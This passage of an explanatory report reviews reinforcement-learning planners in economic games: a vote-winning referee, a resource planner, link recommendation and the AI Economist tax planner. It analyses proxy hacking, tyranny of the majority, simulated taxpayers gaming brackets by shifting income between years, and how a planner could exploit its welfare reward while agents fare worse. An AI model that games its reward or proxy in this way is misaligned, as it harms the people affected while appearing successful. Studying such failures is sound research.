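absolute part = 1.6 × [w × cᵢ + (1 − w) × c₋ᵢ]

relative part = 1.6 × (C/P) × [w × ρᵢ + (1 − w) × ρ₋ᵢ]

Here cᵢ is the player's contribution in coins and ρᵢ is the fraction of the endowment contributed. The other three players' averages are c₋ᵢ and ρ₋ᵢ, and the totals for all four players are C and P. The payout depends more on the player's own contribution as w increases, and v sets whether contributions count in coins or as fractions. The libertarian rule has w = 1 and v = 0, the liberal egalitarian rule has both equal to 1, and w = 1/4 with v = 0 gives equal shares.

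The team then held a tournament in which rules from this family competed for the votes of simulated players. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), the preprint of the study, reports results for nine of them. The liberal egalitarian rule beat all the others, with 53.3% of the votes against the libertarian rule and about 65% against rules that ignored a player's own contribution. The researchers found no voting cycles like the one among the three neighbours. They made the liberal egalitarian rule the planner's only opponent in training.

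### What the reward measures

During training, a formula decided how the simulated players voted. In the pilot studies, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to their endowment. For each player, let R be the sum over ten rounds of payout divided by endowment. The probability that the player votes for referee A over referee B is then

P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

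This is the same logistic curve that turns scores into choices in a reward model, with a slope of 1.4. The planner's reward is the sum of the four probabilities, averaged over games. This is the expected number of votes, from 0 to 4, so the planner gets no bonus for winning a majority in a group.

Dividing by the endowment means a coin wins far more votes when it goes to a poor player. If the two referees are tied, one extra coin over the whole game raises the probability of a vote from 50% to about 67% for a player with an endowment of 2, but only to about 53.5% for a player with an endowment of 10.

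Suppose the planner is tied with its rival in a (10, 2, 2, 2) group and so expects two votes. If it takes three coins from the head player and gives one to each tail player, and nobody changes their contributions, its expected votes rise to 2.40. If all four players have endowments of 10, the same transfer leaves them at 2.00. For small transfers, then, nearly all of the benefit comes from dividing by the endowment, and almost none from the tail players' greater number. The simulated players limit how much the planner can redistribute, because a head player who gets too little back will contribute less.

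Dividing payout by endowment is a modelling choice, and the evidence for it is mixed. Koster and colleagues later tested which variables predicted the votes in their main experiments, and only relative payout did so against every rival. But the preprint's statistics show that plain payout in coins was a clearer predictor against two of the four rivals. Against one of these, the liberal egalitarian rule, plain payout had a t statistic of 5.31 and relative payout one of 4.15 (the t statistic shows how far an effect stands out from the noise). The researchers report that a wide range of slopes led to a similar policy, but changing the slope leaves the division by endowment in place.

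The formula also ignores the coins that players keep. Suppose the head player contributes everything under referee A, gets 6.4 coins back each round and finishes with 64. Under referee B, the same player contributes nothing, gets nothing back and finishes with 100. R is 6.4 under A and 0 under B, so a simulated head player almost certainly votes for A. A real person might well vote for B, which leaves them with 36 more coins.

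The formula also leaves out any concern for other people. After voting, the participants answered seven questions about the two referees. By far the strongest predictor of their vote was which referee they thought would make them individually better off, but they also tended to vote for the one they considered fairer. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was mostly, though not exclusively, self-interested. Some participants may have adjusted their answers to match the vote they had just cast.

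### What the planner learned

Like its rival, the trained planner mostly paid people in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that they contributed. The main difference was that players got almost nothing back unless they contributed roughly half of their endowment. Among the rules the team tested, this scheme balanced the group's total earnings and equality well.

Koster and colleagues take the penalty as a sign that people prefer rules that punish free riders, who benefit from the fund without contributing. That may be true of the real voters, but the simulated ones had no such preference, since their votes depended only on their own payouts. In training, the penalty could win votes only by moving payouts from low contributors to others or by getting players to contribute more.

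### How real people voted

The main test involved 2,508 new participants from Britain and the United States, who played online for real money. After ten practice rounds with equal shares, each group played ten rounds under the trained scheme and ten under one of the baselines, in random order. Nobody told the players the referees' rules, so they had to judge the referees by experience. They then voted for the referee they wanted for a final set of rounds. Separate experiments compared the scheme with human referees and with a planner trained on rational players.

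| Rival | Votes for the trained scheme |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Planner trained on rational players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

These are the figures in the published article. The preprint gives 63.3% for the comparison with human referees.

The narrow overall win against the liberal egalitarian rule hides large differences between groups. The preprint lists how the simulated players voted in each type of group and how real people did:

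| Endowments | Simulated votes for the trained scheme | Real votes for the trained scheme |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 51.9% | 64.5% |

(The preprint's counts by group add up to 53.8% overall, slightly less than the 54.5% in the main text, because the two use different totals for the number of votes.)

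The simulation predicted that the trained scheme would win slightly in every type of group, but the real results ranged from a clear loss to a large win. Under the most unequal endowments, replacing the liberal egalitarian rule with the trained scheme raised the simulated vote share from 50% to 51.3% and lowered the real one from 50% to 43.5%. This kind of reversal makes a proxy hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, though only for this type of group. Averaged over all groups, both the simulated and real votes favoured the trained scheme.

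The published article combines the two most unequal types of group, where the trained scheme won 47.4% of the votes, and reports no reliable difference between the rules. But it used a one-sided test of whether the trained scheme was more popular, which could not show that it was less popular. The 43.5% comes from 372 votes by people who had played together in groups of four, so the loss is less certain than the number of votes suggests.

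The large win under equal endowments has better support. When everyone has 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules pay the same amounts, so the votes against the libertarian rule are a second test of the same comparison. The simulation predicted a vote share of 52.1% in that test, and the real share was 59.9%. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the same researchers, offers a possible reason for the scheme's success in these groups. The planner overpaid generous contributors, which may have helped people learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

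The review also describes a problem with imitation that could contribute to such errors. The planner needs simulated players who react realistically to its rules, but these players imitate people who played under other rules. The researchers can collect data on how people play under the new rules only after they have trained a planner to produce them.

### Why rational players were a poor substitute

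Koster and colleagues also tested whether they needed human data to simulate the players' contributions. They trained a second planner in the same way, but with *rational players* in place of the imitators. Each rational player started with a random level of generosity and adjusted it after every round in whichever direction would have earned them more, assuming the others would contribute the same as before. These players knew the referee's rule exactly and voted by the same formula as the imitators. Any difference between the two planners therefore came from how the simulated players contributed.

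When endowments were unequal, the second planner learned to pay mainly the tail players, who held three of the four votes, and to neglect the head player. In games with real people, the head player soon stopped contributing and the fund shrank. The group as a whole earned less than under the original scheme, as did the tail players, and 57.2% of the 736 participants voted for the original scheme.

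It isn't clear why the policy worked better in training. The rational players may have responded to small incentives that real people, who had to work out the rule from a few rounds of play, didn't notice. When endowments were equal, the two planners behaved almost identically, and the original scheme won 47.9% of the votes, which is consistent with a tie.

### The human referees

To compare the planner with human referees, the researchers recruited 61 people who had already played the game and trained them for up to an hour. The referees practised on simulated players, were told after each game how many votes they had won, and later earned £2 for every real vote. They then divided the fund for new players in (10, 4, 4, 4) groups. To keep speed from influencing the vote, the researchers delayed the planner's decisions by amounts drawn from human response times.

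The human referees reacted less than the planner to what people contributed. They were more reluctant to give the head player a low payout, and they gave tail players too little for contributing generously from small endowments. But they could take a player's past behaviour into account, which the planner couldn't.

The planner practised on about five million simulated games, while each human referee had three full games and a short refresher. Koster and colleagues argue that people also bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair treatment. The result shows that, in one type of group, the planner was better at winning votes than briefly trained people. It provides little evidence about how experienced policymakers would compare, or whether players would have voted the same way if they had known which referee was human.

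### Safeguards and weak points

The players' votes set the odds of a lottery between the two referees. If three players chose referee A and one chose B, the group had a 75% chance of playing its final rounds under A. Each vote moved the odds by 25 percentage points whatever the others did, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference. An ordinary majority vote between two options wouldn't reward insincere voting either, but many votes wouldn't affect the result, so people might vote less carefully.

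The lottery doesn't stop people from trying to influence the planner through how they play, and Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will serve as training data may do so. Head players could, for example, agree to withhold their coins whenever the tail players received more than the libertarian rule would pay them. The simulated head players would learn to do the same, and the next planner would have to offer head players better terms. The original participants had little reason to attempt this, since the researchers tried to stop anyone from taking part more than once.

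The researchers also gave the planner no memory. Its only input is the current round, so it can't build up a record of an individual, and people can inspect its whole policy as a chart of contributions and payouts. The drawback is that it treats someone who contributed generously for nine rounds and then missed one the same as someone who has never contributed.

The network treats the four player positions identically. If two players swap places, their payouts swap too, which rules out a policy such as never paying Player 2. This is a form of impartiality, but the planner can still treat rich and poor players differently because endowments are among its inputs.

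The researchers have considerable influence over the planner because they choose its rival. The reward measures only how the planner compares with the liberal egalitarian rule, which came from a family of rules the researchers had designed. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues present this as a way for humans to keep control over the process. It also means their own ideas about reasonable rules helped shape a policy they credit to the voters.

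In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a planner without a fixed rival. People played the same game twice and voted for the session they preferred. The planner's rule was the same both times, so the sessions differed only in how people happened to play. A simple model trained to predict votes from everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts replaced the handwritten formula. The planner then trained against copies of itself, and the team repeated the process with new participants until the planner stopped improving, after seven iterations.

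The final planner won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result just short of statistical significance. Its policy resembled the original, including the penalty for low contributions, and training it took about a quarter as many human games. The similarity makes it less likely that the original policy resulted from the choice of rival or the voting formula. However, the game was the same and most of the researchers had worked on the original study, so it is unclear whether either method would work as well elsewhere.

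### The tyranny of the majority

A planner trained to win votes may harm a minority to please everyone else, as outcome D harmed Ana in the neighbours' example. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which political theorists call the tyranny of the majority. They argue that it was less acute in their game because most players were disadvantaged. In a DeepMind blog post with the same title as the article, they write that they ensured the better-endowed players were the minority.

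The head player's protection came mainly from being able to keep the coins. The planner trained on rational players favored only the majority, and it lost votes because the head player could stop contributing. A minority without that option would be less protected.

Suppose contributions were compulsory, like taxes, and the group had one poor player with 2 coins a round and three rich players with 10 each. Over ten rounds, the libertarian rule would pay the poor player 32 coins and each rich player 160. Taking 5 coins from the poor player and sharing them among the rich would lower the planner's expected votes from 2 to 1.70, because the voting formula gives so much weight to a poor player's coins. Taking 20 coins would raise them to 2.15. The poor player has only one vote, so once it is lost, the planner can take more without losing any others. Training in small steps might never get past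 the initial drop in votes, but the reward does not rule out the larger transfer.

Koster and colleagues suggest adding terms to the planner's objective that protect minorities, much as laws do. In the preprint, they mention hard or soft constraints that encourage fairness or protect specific groups, without endorsing them. Someone would then have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly, but a main attraction of the method was that researchers wouldn't have to make such choices. Balaguer and colleagues accept that a policy shaped by its users is only as good as the democratic process behind it, and name majority dictatorship and strategic voting as risks.

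### Whether the method is democratic

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name Democratic AI. They describe the work as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy involves much more than finding the policy most people prefer. They draw on several theories of democracy to explain what the method leaves out. For the economist Joseph Schumpeter, the people's main role is to choose leaders, who then govern. The political scientist Robert Dahl emphasised the organisations through which different groups make themselves heard.

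The planner conflicts most directly with deliberative democracy, a tradition that builds on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It holds that people should reach decisions through argument and may change their minds along the way. An algorithm that adds up existing preferences leaves out this process. The players in the investment game voted on their experience of two referees, and the formula that trained the planner fixed in advance what would win a vote. Sætra and colleagues add that critics of Habermas, such as the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, see conflict, emotion and identity as legitimate parts of politics, and a vote-maximising planner leaves these out as well.

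Sætra and colleagues also worry that the label "Democratic AI" may lead people to assume it refers to democracy in general, and lead governments to treat politics as a technical problem. The companies with the data, computers and expertise would then hold so much power that the result might be closer to oligarchy. They don't reject AI in politics, but they want developers to explore how it could help people understand issues and deliberate.

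Koster and colleagues had already written that their results don't support a form of "AI government". They describe Democratic AI as a research method for finding policies that people might like, and they want elected representatives to decide whether to implement them. This addresses the fear that planners will replace politicians, but not the complaint about the name. Tacchetti and colleagues cite the critique and concede more, writing that training AI on votes or numerical rewards gives "only a limited version of democracy" because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They hope that language models will help people find agreement by discussing an issue as well as voting on it.

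## A planner trained on total earnings and put to a vote afterwards

The Democratic AI planner got its reward from votes. Several of the same researchers later worked on *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), which instead rewarded a planner for the players' total earnings, the welfare function that is a plain sum. Players were asked what they thought of the planner only after the game. Real players earned more under this planner than under three simple rules, and the money was spread more equally than under the best-earning of the three. But players gave higher ratings to a one-line formula that the researchers had derived from the planner's behaviour. The ratings came from a questionnaire, not a vote, so the study can't show majority acceptance.

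### The flower field

Four players depend on a field of 200 flowers. In each round the planner, known to the players as the manager, gives each of them some flowers. Players keep as many as they like as earnings and return the rest. Returned flowers grow by 40% and go back into the field, which holds at most 200. If the field falls to zero, it never recovers. Economists call this an iterated trust game because the planner repeatedly hands over resources that the recipients are free to keep.

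If the planner hands out all 200 flowers equally, each player gets 50. If everyone then keeps 14 and returns 36, the field grows back to 200 and the group can repeat the round. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, includes a sample screen from a group that returned less. Two players returned nothing, one returned 14 and one returned 28, so the field dropped from 200 flowers to 58.8 in one round.

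The three simple rules come from one formula:

offer to player i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/C

R is the number of flowers in the field, cᵢ is what the player returned in the last round and C is what all four players returned. The *equal* rule has w = 1, the *proportional* rule has w = 0 and the *mixed* rule has w = 0.5. Under the equal rule, returning one flower adds 1.4 to the field but brings the player only 0.35 in the next round. Under the proportional rule, the player gets all 1.4 back, as long as the field isn't full. However, a player who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to return and can't get back into the game.

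As with Democratic AI, the planner trained on simulated players, which this time imitated the people in 537 recorded games. Its reward was the total number of flowers the four players kept over 40 rounds. Unlike the earlier planner, it had a memory of the game so far and could leave part of the field undistributed.

### Earnings, inequality and participation

The first experiment involved 640 people, with 40 groups under each rule and 40 under the planner. Games lasted 40 rounds, but the players didn't know this.

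| Allocation | Total earnings | Gini coefficient of earnings | Games that lasted with at least one player | Games that lasted with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | low | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | low | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | highest of the three rules | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Trained planner | about 150% above proportional | just over 0.2 | 65% | 55% (see below) |

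Most groups under the equal and mixed rules emptied the field early and everyone ended up with little, so their low inequality is not a sign of success. The proportional rule kept the field alive more often, but always by losing players, sometimes until one person had all the flowers.

The last figure in the table is uncertain. Koster and colleagues write that 65% of the planner's games lasted and that "55% of these" had all four players, which would be about 36% of all its games. But 65% of 40 games is 26, and no whole number of games is 55% of 26. Since 22 of 40 is exactly 55%, the figure probably refers to all games. About a third of the planner's groups still ran out of flowers. The planner kept more players active than the equal and proportional rules did, but its advantage over the mixed rule on that measure wasn't statistically reliable.

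### Scarcity, plenty and free riders

The planner concentrated its offers on a few players when the field was low, much as the proportional rule does, and shared more equally when the field was full. To check that the size of the field caused this change, the researchers gave the planner false information about it in games with simulated players. The planner behaved much like the proportional rule when the field's size was understated by 90%, and shared more equally when it was overstated.

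Players who kept everything typically got no offers for one to five rounds, then a more generous one. The researchers interpret the larger offer as a way of coaxing them back. This pattern punishes free riding but, unlike the proportional rule, gives players a way back into the game.

Among the planner's games that lasted all 40 rounds, those with higher total earnings also tended to be more equal (the correlation between earnings and the Gini coefficient was −0.5). Under the proportional rule, games with higher earnings tended to be less equal (a correlation of 0.69). The same was true of the planner's games in which the field collapsed early.

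### A one-line version of the planner

A neural network's policy is hard to explain to the people it governs, so the researchers looked for a formula that would do the same job. They kept the formula for the simple rules but let w depend on the field:

w = (R/200)²²

They chose the exponent of 22 because it gave simulated players the highest total earnings. Approval therefore had no part in designing this *interpolating* rule either. The effect of such a large exponent is easiest to see from what the rule offers a player who returned nothing in the last round:

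| Flowers in the field | w | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Players can return only whole flowers, so an offer of less than one shuts them out. Free riders are therefore excluded until the others have nearly refilled the field, and then get enough to take part properly. In simulations with smaller exponents, free riders were readmitted earlier, but with offers too small to be of much use.

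In a second experiment with real players, groups earned more under the planner and the interpolating rule than under the proportional rule, with no reliable difference in earnings between the first two. The interpolating rule produced the least inequality of the three. The researchers then retrained the planner on a larger set of games and compared it with the interpolating rule in 80 groups each. Groups earned slightly more under the new planner, again with more inequality.

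A final experiment tested whether the planner's advantage would fade as people got used to it. Groups played three games in a row, either under the retrained planner or under the proportional rule with extra instructions on how to sustain the field. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule.

### What the players preferred

After the second and third experiments, players rated their manager on a five-point scale. They considered the interpolating rule fairer than the planner, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. They rated the rule higher even than the retrained planner, under which they earned more. If the designer had wanted approval, total earnings would have been a hackable proxy for it under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because replacing the rule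 with the planner raised earnings and lowered the ratings.

However, players under the interpolating rule read how it would treat them when the field was full and when it was low, while players under the planner read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The researchers kept the planner's description vague on purpose, which could account for much of the difference in how understandable the managers seemed and perhaps some of the difference in how fair they seemed. Each group also played under only one manager, so no player compared the two directly. Testing both without any explanation, as in the first experiment, would have shown how much of the preference came from the allocations.

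Players may also have preferred the interpolating rule because it left them more equal. Koster and colleagues show in the preprint that the planner, unlike the rule, sometimes cut off people who had just returned a sizeable amount. That would probably feel arbitrary to someone who had done their part, even if it helped the group's total.

### When maximising the total also spreads it

Nothing in the planner's reward favoured equality. A single player with the whole field can keep 57 flowers a round and return 143, which grow back to 200. Four players with 50 flowers each can also keep 57 between them, so both arrangements earn the planner the same reward.

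They differed because people behaved differently. In the simulations, a player left alone with the field returned more than was needed to refill it, and any growth beyond 200 flowers was lost. Groups of four under the equal and mixed rules returned far too little. The planner and the interpolating rule brought returns close to the ideal of about 71% for most of the time that all four players were active. Sharing the field raised the total because more people could keep what a lone player would have wasted. The threat of exclusion stopped them from keeping too much.

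This depends on the players being equally productive. If one player's returned flowers grew by 60% instead of 40%, that player could keep 75 flowers a round from the whole field, while an equal split in which everyone returned the same fraction would yield about 62 in total. A planner rewarded for the total would then have a reason to give everything to that player, and the others would be unlikely to approve.

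Even in the original game, the reward produced only as much equality as helped to raise total earnings. When the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the retrained planner's reward, simulated players became more equal but earned less. They also varied the field's maximum size and growth rate in simulation. When resources were more plentiful, players under the planner earned more and were more equal, while scarcer resources made all the allocation methods do worse by about the same amount.

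### A planner that recommends links

A planner can also influence a group by changing who interacts with whom. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, placed 16 people in a network. In each of 15 rounds, every player chose whether to cooperate. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. A planner then recommended links to make or break, and the players accepted or rejected each recommendation.

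The planner's reward combined the players' capital with a measure of how good its recommendations were, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what a reward for earnings alone would do. The planner trained on bots whose behaviour the researchers had fitted to human data, but the following results all come from real people. Across all conditions, groups started with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%. By the last round the rates were:

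- 42.8% in networks that never changed
- 57.0% with random recommendations
- 61.2% with a rule that separated cooperators from free riders
- 77.7% with the trained planner

The separating rule came from *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020). In that paper's experiments, bots with hand-written rules for changing people's links raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%, so the 61.2% isn't necessarily the limit of what such rules can do.

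The trained planner linked cooperators to each other and broke up links between free riders, but early in the game it often connected free riders to cooperators. Free riders ended up with a few neighbours, nearly all cooperative, rather than being isolated. As in the flower field, a simple rule copied from the planner worked about as well. The rule recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a free rider with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. When McKee and colleagues created just as many links but ignored people's behaviour, cooperation fell.

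Inequality was low under the planner, but the average free rider never earned less than the average cooperator. Someone who judges fairness by the gaps between people's earnings would be satisfied, while someone who thinks free riders should earn less would not. Players could refuse a link, which gave them more immediate control than a questionnaire at the end. But they could accept a link without approving of the planner, and nobody could opt out of its recommendations altogether.

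### Networks of resource pools, in simulation only

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, combined the shared resource with a network. Each of 50 simulated individuals has a pool that it shares with its neighbours, so most belong to several pools. Cooperators contribute to every pool they belong to, the contributions grow, and the planner divides each pool among its members. The individuals followed a fixed formula that made them likely to copy neighbours who had done better. They didn't imitate people, and no people took part.

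The planner's reward was the average amount that individuals held, with no term for cooperation or equality. On networks with a few highly connected members, cooperation under the planner rose to nearly 100% within 200 steps, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. Under proportional sharing, cooperation reached about 50% and the Gini coefficient was 0.65. Cooperation collapsed under equal sharing. Oin and colleagues caution that the reward does not guarantee low inequality.

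The planner's approach to scarcity was nearly the reverse of the one in the flower field. In networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours, equal sharing made up about 40% of the policy when a pool's members were very poor, but only about 1% when they were somewhat better off. This is probably because individuals in this model need a minimum holding before they can cooperate, so helping the poorest allows them to contribute again. Scarcity here also referred to what the members held, not to the size of the pool.

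On new networks and over 20,000 steps, the trained planner became unreliable. On two of the four network types, its early gains faded and inequality rose. A simpler rule derived from it, which used both the members' holdings and the number of neighbours, kept cooperation high on all four.

The reward alone was also not enough for the planner to find a good policy. In eight training runs with no other guidance, cooperation averaged 5%. When the planner began by imitating the equal and proportional rules, cooperation averaged 61%, but no run passed 90%. Seven of eight runs passed 90% once the planner could also imitate a version of the interpolating rule from the flower field. Koster and colleagues had derived that rule from a planner trained on imitations of real players.

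## Tax planners rewarded for equality, and agents who avoid the tax

The planner in the flower field made earnings more equal only where that raised the total. A designer who wants equality for its own sake can put it in the reward. Zheng, Trott and colleagues, most of them at the software company Salesforce, did this in *The AI Economist* (2021) with a planner that sets income tax. The taxpayers were learning agents too, and those with high incomes learned to pay less by moving income from one year to another to use the lowest tax rates.

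### A simulated economy

Four or ten agents move around a grid with patches of wood and stone. They gather these materials, trade them for coins on an open market and build houses, each from one unit of wood and one of stone. A builder earns 10 to 30 coins per house, depending on skill. Every action also takes labour, from 0.05 units for a trade to 2.1 for a house. Without taxes, the least skilled builders learned to live by gathering and selling materials, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build, although nobody had programmed these roles.

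A game lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner chooses a tax rate between 0% and 100% for each of seven income brackets, and the same rates apply to every agent. A bracket's rate applies only to the part of an agent's income that falls inside it. At the end of the year, the planner collects the tax and divides it equally among the agents, so those with low incomes can get back more than they paid. The planner sees each agent's coins and last year's income, but not its skill or how hard it worked.

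An agent's utility depends on the coins it has after tax, C, and on all the labour it has done so far, L:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η) − L

With η = 0.23, the value Zheng and colleagues used, each extra coin adds slightly less utility than the one before. It adds about 0.59 for an agent with 10 coins and about 0.20 for an agent with 1,000. The agent's reward at each step is the change in its utility.

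### The planner's two objectives

Zheng and colleagues trained separate planners on two welfare functions. The first is *inverse-income-weighted utility*, an average of the agents' utilities in which each agent's weight is proportional to 1/C. An agent with 10 coins therefore counts four times as much as one with 40. The second is *equality times productivity*. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality for N agents is

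equality = 1 − N/(N−1) × Gini

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| / (2N × ΣC)

Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything. If four agents have 10, 10, 20 and 40 coins, the Gini coefficient is 0.3125 and equality is 0.583. Multiplying equality by the total of 80 coins gives a score of 46.7.

The product looks like an even compromise, but multiplying it out shows how it treats each agent. With four agents, sorted from poorest to richest, it equals

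2 × C₍₁₎ + 4/3 × C₍₂₎ + 2/3 × C₍₃₎ + 0 × C₍₄₎

This is a generalized Gini function, except that the richest agent's coins have no weight. If that agent gains a coin, the total rises, but equality falls by enough to cancel the gain. If the agent drops from 40 coins to 20, the score stays at 46.7. The objective therefore doesn't reward levelling down, but doesn't always penalise it. The planner still has reasons to let the richest agent earn, because it can tax the income and the other agents sell materials to that agent.

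The second objective also does not account for labour. A tax that made everyone work twice as hard for a few more coins would raise the score, even if every agent's utility fell.

### Paying the planner for changes in welfare

The planner's reward at each step is the change in the chosen welfare function since the step before:

reward(t) = swf(t) − swf(t−1)

Siddique and colleagues use the same kind of reward, which adds up over a game to the final welfare minus the starting welfare. Giving the planner the full welfare score at every step would reward it repeatedly for the same coins, while giving it the score only at the end would leave it to work out which of a thousand steps had affected the result.

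Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) note in the first version of the work that the planner's rewards add up to final welfare only if they are not discounted. The 2021 version multiplies later rewards by 0.998 for every step of delay. A gain in the last step of the game then counts for about 13.5% as much as the same gain at the start, so the planner earns more reward by raising welfare early.

### Training both sides

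The planner and the agents each learn from a reward that depends on the other's behaviour, so the best strategy for each keeps changing as the other learns. An agent that faces the full penalty for labour before it has learned to earn tends to learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first and raised the penalty gradually. They then added taxes and continued training for another billion steps. The tax rates were close to random at first, so the agents learned to respond to many different schedules before the planner began to optimise.

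### Gains over the Saez tax

Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with a free market without taxes, with a simplified version of the US federal income tax of 2018, and with a tax that follows a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez:

rate at income z = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than z, and a describes the shape of the income distribution around z. The *elasticity*, e, is roughly the percentage by which people's income rises when the share of each coin they keep after tax rises by 1%. The formula gives the best tax in a simple economy where people decide only how much to work. In a test economy of this kind with 100 agents, the trained planner's tax schedule nearly matched the formula's.

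In the building economy, the planner improved on the Saez tax by these amounts on the open map:

| Agents | Inverse-income-weighted utility | Equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 8% | over 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

The ranking of the other taxes depended on the welfare function. The Saez tax always beat the US schedule on weighted utility but often lost to it on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. The trained planner scored highest on both, except for a statistical tie with the US schedule on one of the other maps. But it had an advantage because Zheng and colleagues retrained it for each function they measured.

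In the four-agent economy, a standard regression put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the researchers helped the Saez formula by using about 3, the value at which it produced the most welfare. With G = 0.4 and a = 1.5, for example, this change lowers the formula's tax rate from 31% to 12%.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this mismatch to trade. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the best builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the two least skilled builders, who never earned enough to reach that bracket. The Saez formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect other people's incomes.

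In the four-agent economy, the trained planner's tax rates are on average highest on income between 39 and 160 coins, and lowest on income from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Other maps produced different schedules, depending partly on which agents could reach the wood. Zheng and colleagues write that the simulations are too complex for an intuitive explanation of these differences, but they take the differences as evidence that the method adapts. The differences also make a schedule from one map a poor guide to another map, let alone to a real country, and Zheng and colleagues warn against applying the results to real countries.

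The 2020 version includes a test with people, who played for money on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. With simulated agents, the planner in that version scored 16% higher than the Saez tax on equality times productivity. With people, it scored about the same as the Saez tax on that measure but higher on weighted welfare.

### Moving income between years

Under the schedule with high rates in the middle, agents with high incomes learned to move work and income from one tax year to another so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. They could have done this, for example, by stockpiling wood and stone in one year and building in the next, because only coins count as income in the simulation.

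A simplified schedule shows why this pays. Suppose the tax is 10% on the first 40 coins, 50% on income between 40 and 160, and 10% on anything above that. An agent earns 280 coins over two years.

- If it earns 140 in each year, it pays 4 coins on the first 40 and 50 on the next 100. That is 54 a year, or 108 in total.
- If it earns nothing in the first year and 280 in the second, it pays 4 on the first 40, 60 on the next 120 and 12 on the last 120. That is 76 in total.

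Bunching the income saves 32 coins because the agent passes through the 50% bracket once instead of twice. The agent doesn't need an idle year to get this saving, since it also pays 76 coins in tax if it earns 40 and then 240.

Under rising rates of 10% up to 40 coins, 30% from 40 to 160 and 50% above 160, an agent that earns 140 coins in each of two years pays 34 a year, or 68 in total. Bunching all 280 coins into the second year raises its tax to 4 + 36 + 60 = 100 coins, which is 32 more. Whenever marginal rates only rise with income, an agent can't pay less tax on a fixed total than it would by earning the same amount each year. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found no such tax gaming under the US schedule, where rates rise with income.

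The agents' utility function also puts little penalty on bunching. It adds up labour across years, so working twice as hard one year and not at all the next is no worse than working at a steady pace, and the agents have no living costs to cover in the idle year. Most employees couldn't do this, but business owners can sometimes choose when to report income without changing when they work.

### Whose exploit it was

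The agents exploited the planner's rule by timing their income to avoid tax. Each agent was rewarded for its coins after tax, minus its labour, so avoiding tax raised its reward and its training worked as intended. The avoidance lowered the planner's reward, which was equality times productivity. Tax revenue is shared equally among four agents, so an agent that avoids 32 coins of tax loses 8 from its own share and ends up 24 ahead. The other three lose 8 coins each. If the avoider is the richest, the planner's reward falls by 32.

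The planner therefore had an incentive to close the gap, which it could have done with a schedule of rising rates. It presumably kept the low rates on higher incomes because they encouraged enough building to outweigh the lost tax. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the planner's taxes outperformed the others despite the gaming.

A planner that exploited its own reward would raise the welfare score while leaving the agents worse off, for instance by getting them to overwork for a few more coins. Zheng and colleagues report no such case, but they judged each planner mainly by the formula it was trained on, so a planner that had exploited its reward would appear successful. They also reported equality and productivity separately, which would reveal a planner that had sacrificed one for the other but not one that had ignored the agents' labour.

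### Later assessments

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive". The ranking of taxes depends on the welfare function, and the agents can respond to a tax only in ways the simulation allows. Zheng and colleagues claim their method escapes the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to each new policy. That is true of the responses available to them, such as working less or at a different time, but the agents can't hide income, move abroad or campaign against the tax.

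Rawat describes a larger simulation, TaxAI, in which up to 10,000 households work, save and consume, and in which households again learned to avoid tax. Rawat presents this as something the smaller economy could not have shown, although Zheng and colleagues had already found avoidance there. A later method, tested in TaxAI with 1,000 households, reportedly produced four times as much output per person as the Saez tax and nineteen times as much as the US schedule. Gains that large are hard to believe of any change in income tax, and probably arise because the simulated economy reacts to tax far more strongly than a real one.

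### A language model as tax planner

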